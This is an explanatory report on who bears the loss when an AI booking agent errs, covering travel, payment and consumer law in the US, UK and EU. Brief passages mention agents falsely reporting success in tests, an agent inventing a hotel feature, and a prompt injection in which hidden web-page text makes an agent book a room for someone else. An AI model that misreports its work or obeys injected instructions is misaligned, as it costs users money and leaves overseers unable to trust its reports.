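If the agent provider's app shows the flight and the room together, charges $1,690 in one checkout and confirms both, the booking is a package under the 2015 directive, because the traveller chose both before paying and paid a total price. The provider is the organiser, even if the airline and the hotel remain the merchants of record, since separate contracts can still form a package. If the agent only fills in the checkout of an online travel agency, the agency is the more likely organiser.

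If the agent buys a flight on the airline's website and then books a room on the hotel's website, the purchases probably fail the data test. The agent gives both companies the same name and email address, but the airline sends nothing to the hotel. If the agent instead follows an "add a hotel" link on the airline's confirmation page, and the airline passes on the required details, the trip may become a package with the airline as organiser. The traveller would get very different protection depending on whether the agent followed that link.

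A lawyer for the traveller could still argue that the chat was the point of sale. The traveller chose the flight and hotel there before paying for either, and the 2015 directive's definition of a point of sale includes online sales facilities similar to a retail website. The agent provider would reply that it sells no travel and only acts for the customer, like an assistant using the customer's credit card. That reply is fairly convincing for a browser agent that pays the sellers' own prices on their own sites, but much less so if the provider earns commission on the room or takes the payment itself.

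Showing "$1,690 in total" before payment helps the traveller catch a mistake, but it also looks like a total price for a package, so it could help make the provider an organiser. A provider that wants to avoid this has a reason to show the two prices on separate screens, which would be worse for the traveller.

If the trip is a package and the airline cancels the flight, the organiser has to find a suitable alternative or, if the contract ends, refund the whole trip within 14 days. The traveller doesn't have to deal with the airline and the hotel separately. Under the revised rules, the airline would have to repay the organiser within seven days. The organiser would also have to acknowledge a complaint within seven days and give a reasoned answer within 60 days.

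The traveller can cancel a package at any time before departure, but the organiser may charge a reasonable fee. The fee can be most of the price if the traveller cancels close to departure.

A less well-known part of the 2015 directive may matter more when the agent books a room in the wrong city. It makes a company that agrees to arrange a package liable for errors made during the booking process, unless the traveller caused them. If the Dublin traveller wrote "Naples, Italy" and the agent booked Florida, the company is responsible for the error. If the traveller wrote only "Naples", the company will say the traveller caused the error, but a flight to Italy in the same order makes that claim hard to believe.

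### What the Chicago traveller gets back

Suppose that on 1 March the agent books and pays for the right flight and a hotel room in the wrong Naples, dealing directly with the airline and the hotel. The airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, after which the ticket is nonrefundable. The room costs $160 a night for four nights. At the refundable rate, the guest can cancel for free until 10 May, after which the hotel keeps the price of one night. At the nonrefundable rate, the hotel keeps the full $640 whenever the guest cancels.

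| When the traveller notices | Refundable room | Nonrefundable room | Flight, if the traveller gives up the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one hour | $640 | $0 | $1,050 |
| After two days | $640 | $0 | $0 |
| On arrival, 12 May | $480 | $0 | $0 |

For the room, the rate matters far more than how quickly the traveller discovers the mistake. A traveller who booked the refundable rate gets back the same $640 after two days as after an hour, but one who booked the nonrefundable rate is in McKay's position immediately.

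The first day matters because the flight can still be refunded. If the Florida room is nonrefundable, a traveller who notices the mistake after an hour can cancel the whole trip and lose $640. Cancelling two days later costs $1,690. Keeping the flight and buying a second $640 room, this time in Italy, brings the total to $2,330, which is $530 over the budget. If an agency sold the flight, even the $1,050 refund in the first row would depend on the agency's own policy.

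The traveller also needs a room for the night of arrival. If the only suitable one in Naples, Italy, costs $750, the trip comes to $1,960 with the refundable booking and $2,440 with the nonrefundable one. The $480 refund depends on the traveller contacting the Florida hotel before it records a no-show, because many hotels then charge for the full stay. The time difference helps, since noon in Italy is 6 a.m. in Florida.

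The zeros in the table are the refunds the hotel owes under its terms, but it may agree to refund more. It has more reason to agree on 2 March, when it has ten weeks to resell the room, than on 12 May, when it has an afternoon. An agent that discovers a mistake in a nonrefundable booking should tell the traveller immediately and offer to write to the hotel that day.

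## Who bears the loss when a charge is disputed?

If the hotel refuses a refund, the traveller can dispute the charge with the issuer, which may recover the money through a chargeback. Either way, the traveller, the issuer, the merchant of record or the agent provider loses $640. The law sets out what the issuer owes its customer, and the card network's private rules determine whether the issuer can pass the loss on to the merchant.

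### From complaint to decision

A dispute over a hotel charge usually goes like this:

1. **The traveller complains.** Visa tells cardholders to take questions about a charge to their issuer. For a US credit card, the legal deadline for reporting a billing error is 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement that shows it.
2. **The issuer picks a reason code.** The code names the type of complaint and determines what evidence matters. Mastercard's code 4837, for example, means "No Cardholder Authorization", according to TabaPay's *3D Secure Liability Shift*, a payment company's guide for developers.
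3. **The traveller gets temporary relief.** A US bank that needs more than ten business days to investigate a debit card error generally has to credit the account in the meantime. A credit card customer can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates.
4. **The issuer sends the dispute through the card network.** It goes to the acquirer, the bank that handles the hotel's card payments, which normally takes the money back from the hotel.
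5. **The hotel accepts the loss or sends evidence.** This could be the booking confirmation, the cancellation terms and a record of the traveller's approval.
6. **The issuer reviews the evidence.** If the two banks still disagree, the network can make the final decision between them.
7. **The credit becomes permanent or the issuer reverses it.** A traveller who loses can still rely on any legal rights against the issuer, and a hotel that loses may still claim that the traveller owes the money under the contract.

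The 60-day deadline can pass before a trip begins. If the agent pays for the room on 1 March and the statement goes out on 5 March, the deadline is 4 May, eight days before the traveller arrives and can see the hotel. Network rules often allow more time for a service that the customer receives later, so the traveller should ask the issuer about both deadlines.

A hotel may also give a refund without contesting the dispute. Merchants with many chargebacks risk penalties or the loss of their card processing, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the US law firm Goodwin.

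### Three different complaints

When a traveller says "I didn't authorise this payment", the dispute is about who had permission to pay, and the evidence is the traveller's instructions, the login records and any signed mandate. "The room wasn't as described" is a complaint about the seller, and the evidence is the hotel's listing and the room the guest found on arrival.

A complaint that the agent chose badly fits neither of these. Here, the agent had permission to pay and the hotel provided the room it advertised, but the traveller wanted a different one. The law firm FBT Gibbons calls such purchases "misauthorized" in its article *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* and expects them to become one of the main areas of dispute.

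Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight with one hour between planes. The ticket meets every condition the user stated, but the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags in that hour. The user could argue that any ticket has to be usable in practice, so the agent had no permission to buy this one. The airline would reply that it sold a valid ticket to a customer who asked for it.

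The traveller has a reason to present an agent's bad choice as one of the other two complaints, because those have established procedures. Goodwin warns merchants to expect this. But misreporting the problem is unfair to a hotel that described its room accurately, and a traveller who approved the room and then denies having done so is making a false claim. The better course is to tell the issuer exactly what the agent did and let the issuer decide whether any category applies.

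### US debit cards and bank transfers

Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person a means of access, such as a card or a code, the person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that they no longer are.

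The official commentary on the rule covers people who exceed the authority a consumer has given them. If a consumer gives a relative a debit card to buy groceries and the relative also buys a television, the consumer is fully liable. By the same logic, a traveller who gives an AI agent a debit card to book a hotel in Italy has to pay if the agent books one in Florida.

Lawyers disagree about how settled the law is on who bears the loss. The law firm Goodwin considers it largely settled between users and their banks, and says that a user who hands over credentials is responsible for what follows, whether the recipient is a human or an AI. FBT Gibbons reaches a similar result but sees it as a gap that no regulator has addressed, because the rule didn't anticipate standing permission to buy things the consumer hasn't seen. After a symposium with banks, merchants and consumer advocates, CBA,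 the trade association for US consumer banks, concluded that it is uncertain how existing protections apply to agents' payments.

The exception probably applies to most agents. It refers to a "person", and although a language model is not a person, the company that runs the agent is a legal person, and the consumer gave that company the means to pay. The result seems harsh because the rule was written with relatives and colleagues in mind, whom a consumer can judge for themselves. A court or regulator could still decide that software needs a different rule.

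The exception also affects how a user should withdraw permission. Turning off purchases in the agent's app may stop the agent, but it doesn't notify the bank. A traveller who no longer trusts an agent should turn off purchases and tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission.

When a transfer is unauthorised, as with a stolen card, the consumer's loss is limited to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and generally to $500 if they take longer. They can lose more if they leave an unauthorised transfer on a statement unreported for over 60 days. The card networks' "zero liability" promises often reduce the loss to nothing, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains.

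Regulation E gives debit card customers no right to dispute a charge over the quality of a hotel. They have to rely on the card network's chargeback rules, which the bank applies.

Other payment methods can protect the traveller less than cards do. US wire transfers fall under state commercial law, which usually lets a bank hold the customer to a payment, even an unauthorised one, if the bank properly followed an agreed security procedure. FBT Gibbons points out that x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay in digital currency, has no chargebacks. An agent that chose x402 to save a small card fee could leave the traveller with no way to dispute the $640.

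### US credit cards

Federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But under Regulation Z, which implements the law, a purchase is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit.

Actual authority is what the traveller permitted, such as "book a refundable room in Naples, Italy". Implied authority covers what the agent reasonably needs to do to carry that out, such as paying a compulsory city tax. Apparent authority exists if the cardholder's own conduct gives others good reason to believe that the buyer has permission, even if the buyer doesn't.

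In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a US appeals court ruled that a company had to pay for fuel a pilot had charged to its card for flights it hadn't allowed. The company was liable because it had given him the card and the fuel sellers had no reason to know about the limit.

An agent with a saved card is in much the same position as the pilot. If it fills in a hotel's ordinary web form, the hotel sees a valid card and the right name, but not the instructions the traveller typed into a chat. Goodwin says the test arguably covers agents that exceed their actual authority. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that courts have not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI systems, so the outcome is uncertain.

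A signed mandate could change who bears the loss. If a Florida hotel receives a mandate that allows only hotels in Italy and still sells the agent a room, it can hardly claim that the agent appeared to have permission. The same limit gives the traveller much less protection if it stays on the agent provider's servers, where the hotel can't see it.

Regulation Z also gives credit card customers the right, which debit card customers lack, to dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin thinks this makes it easier to get out of an agent's purchase, and expects the merchant to bear the loss in practice.

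That right is less helpful when the agent picked the wrong city. The hotel agreed to provide a room in Florida and is ready to do so. The traveller could say they never accepted the room, but the regulation also refers to acceptance by the consumer's "designee", and the hotel will argue that the agent was one. The right also doesn't cover complaints about the quality of a service the customer has accepted. A guest who finds a dirty room should complain at check-in, because staying for all four nights makes the dispute much harder to win.

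Some general rules on electronic contracts don't fit either. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) lists a US model law that covers mistakes an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. That might help a person who types "11 rooms" into a hotel's booking bot, but here the traveller's own agent made the mistake.

### Consent in the UK and the EU

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment counts as authorised only if the payer has consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer must give that consent in the form agreed with the bank or other payment provider.

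If the payer didn't consent to a payment, the payment provider generally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. The provider also has the burden of proof, and a record that the card was used isn't always enough. If the card was stolen, the payer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss in the UK or €50 in the EU. A payer who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence can be liable for the whole amount.

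Under these rules, a traveller who approves the exact payment in a banking app has clearly consented to it, even if the hotel is in the wrong city. Media Drum World similarly warns UK users of Muse that tapping "yes" on a wrong order may make it harder to argue that the mistake wasn't theirs.

Responsibility is harder to settle when a payment breaks a limit the traveller set earlier. If the limit is part of a mandate held by the bank, like the one in the pizza trial, a payment above it falls outside the series of payments the traveller agreed to, and the bank should refund it. If the traveller gave the limit only to the agent provider, the bank can say that it received consent in the agreed form and knew of no limit. The traveller's dispute is then mainly with the agent provider. A bank might also claim that sharing login details with an agent was grossly negligent, but this would be hard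 to argue if the bank had encouraged customers to use agents.

The Consumer Credit Act 1974 also protects UK credit card customers when someone uses their credit without acting, or being treated as acting, as their agent. Parliament wrote this rule with people in mind, decades before software could make purchases, and it raises the same question as the American test of authority.

Payers also have eight weeks to ask for a refund if they authorised a payment through the merchant without an exact amount and the charge is more than they could reasonably have expected. This could help a traveller in Dublin whose agent agreed to an open-ended hotel bill. It would not help if the agent booked a room in the wrong place at the price the traveller expected.

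### Does Section 75 apply?

Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a UK credit card company jointly liable with the seller if the seller misrepresents something or breaks the contract. It applies to items priced above £100 and up to £30,000. A guest whose hotel closes before the trip can claim the full price from the card company. This is much stronger protection than a chargeback, which is based on card network rules rather than a legal right.

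The consumer group Which? says it isn't yet known whether Section 75 or chargeback would cover purchases made through an AI platform, according to Media Drum World. Section 75 cover is uncertain because it requires a link between the customer, the card company and the seller. If the agent enters the traveller's own credit card on the hotel's website, the link looks the same as in any other online purchase. If the agent provider charges the traveller's card and then pays the hotel separately, the hotel may fall outside that link.

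Single-use cards, which Muse sometimes pays with in the United States, raise the same problem. If a provider used them in the UK, the card company might argue that the single-use card, not the customer's credit card, had paid the hotel. The result would probably depend on the contracts between the companies, which a customer can't see. Travellers who want this protection would be safer having the agent pay the hotel directly with their own credit card.

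Even if Section 75 applies, it covers only cases where the seller misrepresents something or breaks its contract. The Florida hotel did neither, so the card company would owe nothing for the agent's mistake.

TrueLayer's chief executive, Francesco Simoneschi, reportedly said after the pizza trial that existing buyer protection would apply if an agent ordered the wrong product. That protection can't be Section 75 or a card chargeback, because the payment went straight from a bank account. The customer would have had rights against Papa John's, which also ran the agent in that trial.

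### What Visa and Mastercard require

According to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026), Visa released a framework for agents' payments on 18 April 2026. Goodwin summarises the main duties of a company that lets users place orders through an agent: register with Visa, verify and authenticate each user's instructions, enforce limits that match them, and keep records of the instructions and transactions.

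The framework also affects how agents pay. FBT Gibbons reports that Visa's rules now require identity checks under its Intelligent Commerce specifications and the use of a token issued for that purpose. Visa says on its developer page that the request for a payment credential must match the user's authenticated instructions, and that the merchant's payment request must match the credential request.

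These checks could block a $900 charge when the traveller approved $640, but they could not block a room in Naples, Florida, if the instructions already named the wrong Naples. The duties don't entitle the cardholder to a refund when an agent chooses badly, though the records would help show what went wrong. A company that complies can still face claims from its own users.

Outsiders can't easily check the details. Visa leaves proprietary information and some security rules out of the public edition of its rulebook. Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents when FBT Gibbons examined them, and the company governs agents through separate programmes such as Agent Pay. A dispute over an agent's Mastercard purchase therefore has to rely on rules written for other situations.

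Card networks divide payments into those the cardholder starts and those the merchant starts later with the cardholder's earlier permission. One difficulty is that when an agent books a hotel room while the traveller is asleep, the payment fits neither group. The traveller does not start it, and the hotel has no earlier permission to rely on because it has never dealt with the traveller before.

Stinson's *Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework* (2026) points out that Visa's framework treats the agent provider as an intermediary in the sale, while most consumer rules still assume that the customer deals directly with the merchant.

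Visa says that since April 2026 merchants have also been able to answer suspected fraud using a standard called Compelling Evidence 3.0 within Order Insight, a service that shows issuers the details of a purchase. A merchant can point to earlier undisputed purchases on the same card that share details with the disputed one, such as the device or internet address. Providing this evidence early can settle a complaint before it becomes a chargeback.

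The change is useful for a shop with regular customers but less so for a hotel in Naples that the traveller has never booked before. An agent on a cloud computer uses that computer's internet address, not the traveller's, so even a returning guest might not match their earlier bookings. The evidence helps to show who made a purchase, but not whether the agent picked the right room.

### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

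American Express has promised something closer to what a traveller would want. In April 2026 it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which is meant to cover charges that result from an AI agent's error. American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, whose published terms still describe the protection as a future service, sets these conditions:

- The customer has a US credit card issued by American Express.
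- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit.
- American Express has received the customer's authenticated instructions from the agent.
- The purchase differs from those instructions.
- The customer has first tried to return the purchase to the merchant, where that is possible.

An eligible customer could recover the full price and other reasonable costs that the error directly caused. This is in addition to the normal dispute process. American Express can refuse claims it can't verify, and can change or suspend the terms at any time.

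If the authenticated instructions say "refundable room in Naples, Italy" and the agent buys a nonrefundable room there, the traveller should qualify for the protection after asking the hotel for a refund, because the purchase differs from the instructions. If the agent misread the request and the traveller authenticated "Naples, Florida", a booking in Florida matches the instructions and the traveller has no claim. The protection therefore covers an agent that departs from its instructions, but probably not one that writes the wrong instructions and gets the traveller to approve them.

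It also matters which agents register. The page lists Google, OpenAI, Delta, Expedia and Hilton among the companies supporting the project, but not Meta, and the specification for registering agents was still unfinished. For now, a traveller can't assume that an American Express card covers an agent's mistakes.

The promise still matters because nobody has to show that the hotel did something wrong. In American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce*, a JPMorgan Payments executive said that whoever made the mistake should ideally be liable, but that there was no answer yet on how to arrange this when an agent is involved.

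### The $640 hotel in four versions

Suppose the Chicago traveller's agent pays $640 for a nonrefundable room with a US credit card, and the hotel is the merchant of record and refuses a refund. Who bears the loss depends on what went wrong. The last column shows the evidence that the first version of AP2 suggested in its table of common disputes.

| What happened | Who probably pays | How sure the law is | Evidence in AP2's early table |
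|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller approved the Florida hotel | The traveller | Fairly sure | The signed order, showing the wrong item |
| The agent broke a signed limit | The hotel if it received the limit, otherwise probably the traveller | Unsure | The difference between the signed limits and the order |
| The hotel misdescribed the room | The hotel | Fairly sure, if the guest has proof | None for this case |
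| A thief used the card | The hotel or the issuer | Very sure that the traveller doesn't | Login and signing records, if the thief took over the agent |

In the first version, the approval screen showed the hotel's name and its Florida address, and the traveller pressed the button to approve. The payment was authorised, and the hotel will provide what it sold. The traveller's best argument is that the screen made the address hard to notice, but that is a complaint about the agent provider and would be hard to win against the hotel.

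In the second version, the traveller signed a mandate that let the agent choose only from a list of hotels in Naples, Italy. The agent booked a hotel in Naples, Florida. If the hotel received the mandate, it should have refused the order, and the traveller has a strong argument that the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority. A credential provider that approved the payment despite the limit may share the blame, depending on its contracts.

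If the agent instead used the hotel's website and never showed it the mandate, the hotel had no reason to suspect that the agent was breaking the traveller's limit. The traveller can prove the breach, but may still lose the dispute with the issuer and have to claim against the agent provider. With a debit card the traveller's position is weaker in both cases, because they gave the agent the means of access.

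In the third version, the agent booked a hotel in the right city, but the room lacks the air conditioning the hotel advertised. Using an agent makes little difference to the traveller's rights, since the hotel failed to provide what it promised. The traveller needs a copy of the original listing, which the agent should have saved before paying. If the listing never mentioned air conditioning and the agent invented it in its summary, the hotel hasn't misdescribed anything, and this is another case of agent error.

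In the fourth version, a thief uses the traveller's card number to book the room. The traveller owes at most $50 and usually nothing. Whether the hotel or the issuer pays often depends on 3-D Secure, which lets the issuer check the cardholder's identity during an online purchase, for example with a code or a fingerprint. As the JPMorgan executive explained, the issuer is liable for fraud if it authenticated the payment, and the merchant is liable if it didn't use 3-D Secure.

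Agents make it harder for a card issuer to verify the cardholder. FBT Gibbons explains that an issuer may see a payment from a data centre, with no typing or screen movements, and demand a code that the agent can't receive. The payment then fails unless the traveller is there to supply the code. A hotel that skips the check to win the sale takes on the risk of fraud.

The answer is also less certain if the thief never had the card. A criminal could hide instructions on a web page that trick the agent into booking a room for someone else. The traveller gets no benefit from that room, but had authorised the agent that paid for it. The traveller ought to win, since the law treats access obtained by fraud differently from access freely given, but a bank could argue that nobody stole the card and that the agent simply made a mistake.

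### Evidence without a verdict

An early AP2 table described six kinds of dispute, including a merchant that doesn't deliver and a customer who falsely claims fraud. The text introduces the table as a guide to how liability could be allocated, but it lists only evidence, not who should pay. Each payment network can set its own liability rules.

The protocol states a general preference that responsibility should fall on the user, the merchant or the issuer in the vast majority of cases, and on an AI agent only if it made a crucial decision that turned out to be wrong. This distinction is strange because choosing the hotel is the agent's main job, and booking the wrong one is a crucial decision by any ordinary standard. It also leaves open which company would pay if the agent were responsible, since an agent has no money of its own.

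The table's most useful distinction is between wrong items that the user approved and wrong items that the user didn't approve. Whoever designs the approval screen has to take care, because a traveller's tap can move the loss from one party to another.

### A separate judgement on whether the agent did its job

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, published in June, start from the case that payment systems handle worst. An agent can have valid permission and make a valid payment to an honest merchant that delivers exactly what the agent ordered, and the user can still lose money because the agent ordered the wrong thing. One of their examples is a travel agent that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong week.

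They split a disputed purchase into six questions:

- Did the agent have permission to act?
- What did it actually do?
- Did that fulfil the user's request?
- If not, who or what caused the failure?
- What loss resulted?
- What should happen to the money?

A card dispute over the Florida room is usually decided on the first question alone, and the hotel wins because the agent had permission. RAILS would add a process called clearing to settle the other questions before the payment becomes final.

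For the Naples hotel, the process would begin with a signed record of the job, which is to book a refundable room in Naples, Italy, from 12 to 16 May for up to $750. The record would also include the criteria for success and the quality of evidence needed. After the booking, the system would collect the hotel's confirmation, the payment receipt and the agent's logs in one file.

Several independent checkers would then examine that file. A program could compare the city and dates, a language model could judge whether the room was quiet enough, and a person could settle any disagreement. Each checker would have to identify the evidence it used. The system would combine their findings to decide whether the agent did the job, who was at fault and how much the user lost.

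That decision produces an instruction to release, refund or claim money, which stays provisional until any appeal period ends. The result also goes into the agent's long-term record, so that an agent with many failures could face stricter checks.

The paper's central guarantee is that no instruction to move a significant amount of money may rest on evidence below the agreed standard. If the standard excludes an agent's own account of events, the agent's statement that "your refundable room is booked" could not trigger a payment by itself. Excluding such accounts is sensible because agents in tests often report success after failing. But the guarantee covers only the type of evidence, so a checker could still misread a genuine hotel receipt and make the wrong decision.

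Like a mandate, the process also can't catch a wrong city in the record that the traveller signed at the start.

It is also unclear who would pay the refund. The Florida hotel fulfilled its contract and has no reason to return $640 just because a clearing system assigns fault to the agent. The agent provider would have to agree in advance to pay, perhaps by setting money aside or buying insurance. RAILS can determine when such an insurer should pay, but it can't make anyone offer the insurance. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan work for a company, Evolutionairy AI, and their argument does not fully support their claim that commerce by agents cannot grow without a mechanism like this one. American Express's planned protection, for example, would settle some of the same cases with an ordinary promise from a card issuer.

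*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a simpler arrangement, in which a neutral account holds the user's money while the agent works and releases it only when there is proof that the agent completed the task. This would prevent payment for a booking that was never made. But if a valid hotel confirmation is enough proof, the mistaken booking in Florida would still trigger payment. The proof would have to include the city and the refund terms, and the hotel would have to wait for its money until someone had checked them. A hotel that sells nonrefundable rooms cheaply in return for early payment has little reason to agree to wait.

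## What does the company behind the agent owe the user?

A traveller who can't get $640 back from the hotel or through the card issuer may still have a claim against the company behind the agent. The claim is simplest when that company also sells the travel, because an airline, for example, is responsible for what it tells its customers. A company such as Meta, whose agent books with other businesses, can reply that it only carried out an order and that the hotel provided what it sold.

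### A chatbot's advice on a discount

The best-known decision on a supplier's own assistant is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Air Canada offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the site's chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, but under the policy on that page, customers could not claim the fare after travelling.

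Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the discount within a week of the first purchase. Air Canada refused to pay. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also given the link.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

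Moffatt won by proving negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care towards the customer, a false or misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Reasonable reliance was the most debatable element, because the correct policy was one click away. But Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website more than another, or have to check one against the other.

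The damages were meant to put Moffatt in the position of someone who had never received the wrong advice. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the reduced fare was about C$380 each way, and the airline offered no other figure, so Rivers used that one. He awarded C$650.88, and interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of C$670.88, so two arithmetic errors seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.

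Air Canada also wanted to deduct a C$200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture. Rivers refused because there was no evidence that Moffatt had accepted it.

### How far the decision reaches

Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision. The tribunal's orders can be enforced through the provincial court, but its reasoning doesn't bind courts. In a post to an academic mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that it isn't clear whether the chatbot used AI.

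The result is still hard to fault. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as a small step from earlier law, under which companies were already liable for their pre-programmed tools. If an airline is responsible for a wrong sentence that an employee typed into a web page, it would be odd for it to escape responsibility by having software write the sentence.

*Moffatt* is a weaker guide to assistants that change bookings. An assistant that cancels the wrong flight, as Delta's reportedly did to Colleen McCarthy, causes a loss even if the customer never relies on anything it writes. A claim for that loss would fit better under the passenger's contract with the airline than under misrepresentation.

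The decision also leaves open whether an airline could protect itself with its terms if it produced them in evidence. Air Canada relied on its terms, but Rivers rejected that defence for lack of evidence because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

### When the traveller brings the agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, known as the principal. For example, a real estate agent might negotiate the purchase of a house for a buyer. Software can't be an agent in this sense because it isn't a legal person, so it can't own anything or be sued.

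The agent's purchases can still bind the user. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a Stanford Law School series on US law, Stern and Greenwood explain that software can form contracts for its users under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that 49 states have enacted. The Naples hotel's contract is therefore with the Chicago traveller, as if the traveller had filled in the booking form.

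The company that runs the software is a legal person, so it may be the traveller's legal agent. A legal agent has a fiduciary duty to act in its principal's best interests. It also has to follow their agreement and avoid conflicts of interest. Suppose the company steered the traveller to a $740 room instead of a $640 one because the more expensive hotel paid it a commission. The room would be within the $750 limit, but if the company had a fiduciary duty, it could be in breach of it.

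To decide whether a company is the customer's legal agent, a court would probably look at the terms the customer accepted and how the customer set up the software. Stern and Greenwood found that some providers already declare themselves legal agents in their terms. Other providers may prefer to call themselves independent contractors because a legal agent's duties are demanding.

Morgan Lewis notes that what a company owes the user may depend on the design of the service, the powers the company gave the software and how the software asks for confirmation, as well as on the label the company uses. A company that advertises a "hands-free" booking assistant would struggle to persuade a court that the assistant only made suggestions and left every check to the customer.

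If an agent goes beyond its permission and the principal then accepts the result, the law may also treat the purchase as approved from the start. Lawyers call this ratification. A traveller who discovers the Florida reservation and asks the hotel to move it to another week could be ratifying the booking. It is safer to object in writing to both the hotel and the agent provider before negotiating.

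### Getting out of the contract with the hotel

In the second part of their series, Stern and Greenwood discuss a UETA rule that seems well suited to agents' mistakes. As they read section 10(2), a customer can reverse a mistaken purchase if the software gave the customer no way to prevent or correct the error. A company can't remove this right in its terms. Stern and Greenwood apply the rule to a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one.

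That reading is generous to the user. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the rule more narrowly, as covering mistakes a person makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. A traveller whose own agent picks the wrong city may not have made a mistake.

The traveller could answer that Muse is someone else's electronic agent, because it belongs to Meta, and that the mistake was typing "Naples" without a country. But the hotel would then lose a sale because of a screen that Meta designed, so a court may well decide that the traveller's complaint is against Meta. Stern and Greenwood call the effects of these rules complex and largely untested.

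Even on Stern and Greenwood's reading, an approval screen would usually defeat the claim. If the agent displayed the Florida address and waited for an answer, the traveller had a chance to correct the error. A customer who passes up that chance, they say, has arguably adopted the purchase. The right would therefore be most useful to someone whose agent booked overnight without asking. They also ask whether such a purchase can be final before the user has had time to review it, and how much time would be reasonable, but there is no legal answer yet.

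Another UETA rule could become more useful as signed mandates become more common. If two parties have agreed on a security procedure, and one skips it and misses an error as a result, the other may be able to reverse the transaction. A hotel might lose the $640 under this rule if it had agreed to check mandates but accepted a forbidden booking without doing so.

Ordinary contract law offers a further way out, called unilateral mistake. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, sets out when one party's mistake can undo a contract. As Stern and Greenwood summarise the test, all of these have to be true:

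- The mistake was about a basic assumption behind the contract.
- It had a material effect that harmed the person who made it.
- That person did not bear the risk of the mistake.
- The other party knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, which means extremely unfair.

The Chicago traveller easily meets the first two, since a room in Florida is useless for a trip to Italy. It is harder to decide who bears the risk. The provider's terms may put it on the traveller, and the hotel could argue that anyone who uses an agent accepts the risk because everyone knows agents make mistakes. Stern and Greenwood doubt whether either the terms or that argument should be enough to make the traveller bear it.

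The claim fails on the last condition. The Florida hotel couldn't have known about the flight to Italy, and charging $640 for a room it kept free isn't extremely unfair. The answer might have been different if the agent had added a note such as "Guest arrives from Naples airport, Italy, at 3 p.m. Please arrange a taxi."

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, an international template for national laws that the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024, would lead to the same result. It treats an automated system's action as the action of whoever uses the system. The other party can rely on that action unless the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. The European Law Institute's model rules on consumers' digital assistants also start by attributing the assistant's actions to the consumer.

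If the hotel knew nothing, then, the traveller usually has to turn to the agent provider.

### The position in the UK

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes much the same view of a supplier's own assistant as the Canadian tribunal. Its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March, states that a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't legally binding, although the consumer law it explains is.

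Most of the examples in the CMA's guidance are about agents that a business uses to deal with its customers, for instance to process refunds. Media Drum World concludes that the guidance doesn't directly settle what happens when a person's own assistant misreads an instruction.

In one CMA example, a deal-comparison service uses an agent to ask customers what they want and recommend the cheapest match. The CMA expects the results to fit the customer's criteria, and expects the company to disclose how much of the market it searched and any links it has with suppliers. An agent provider that kept offering nonrefundable rooms to people who wanted refundable ones would not meet the first expectation. But the example ends with a recommendation, so it doesn't cover who should pay once the agent has bought such a room.

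Meta changed its UK terms for Muse after several weeks of talks with the CMA. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, says in LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* that the changes make the terms fairer and that the regulator now has to examine how Muse works in practice. Media Drum World and Realtid's *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent* report that Meta must now provide the service with reasonable skill and care. The terms also warn that Muse can give inaccurate answers and may not complete actions as intended.

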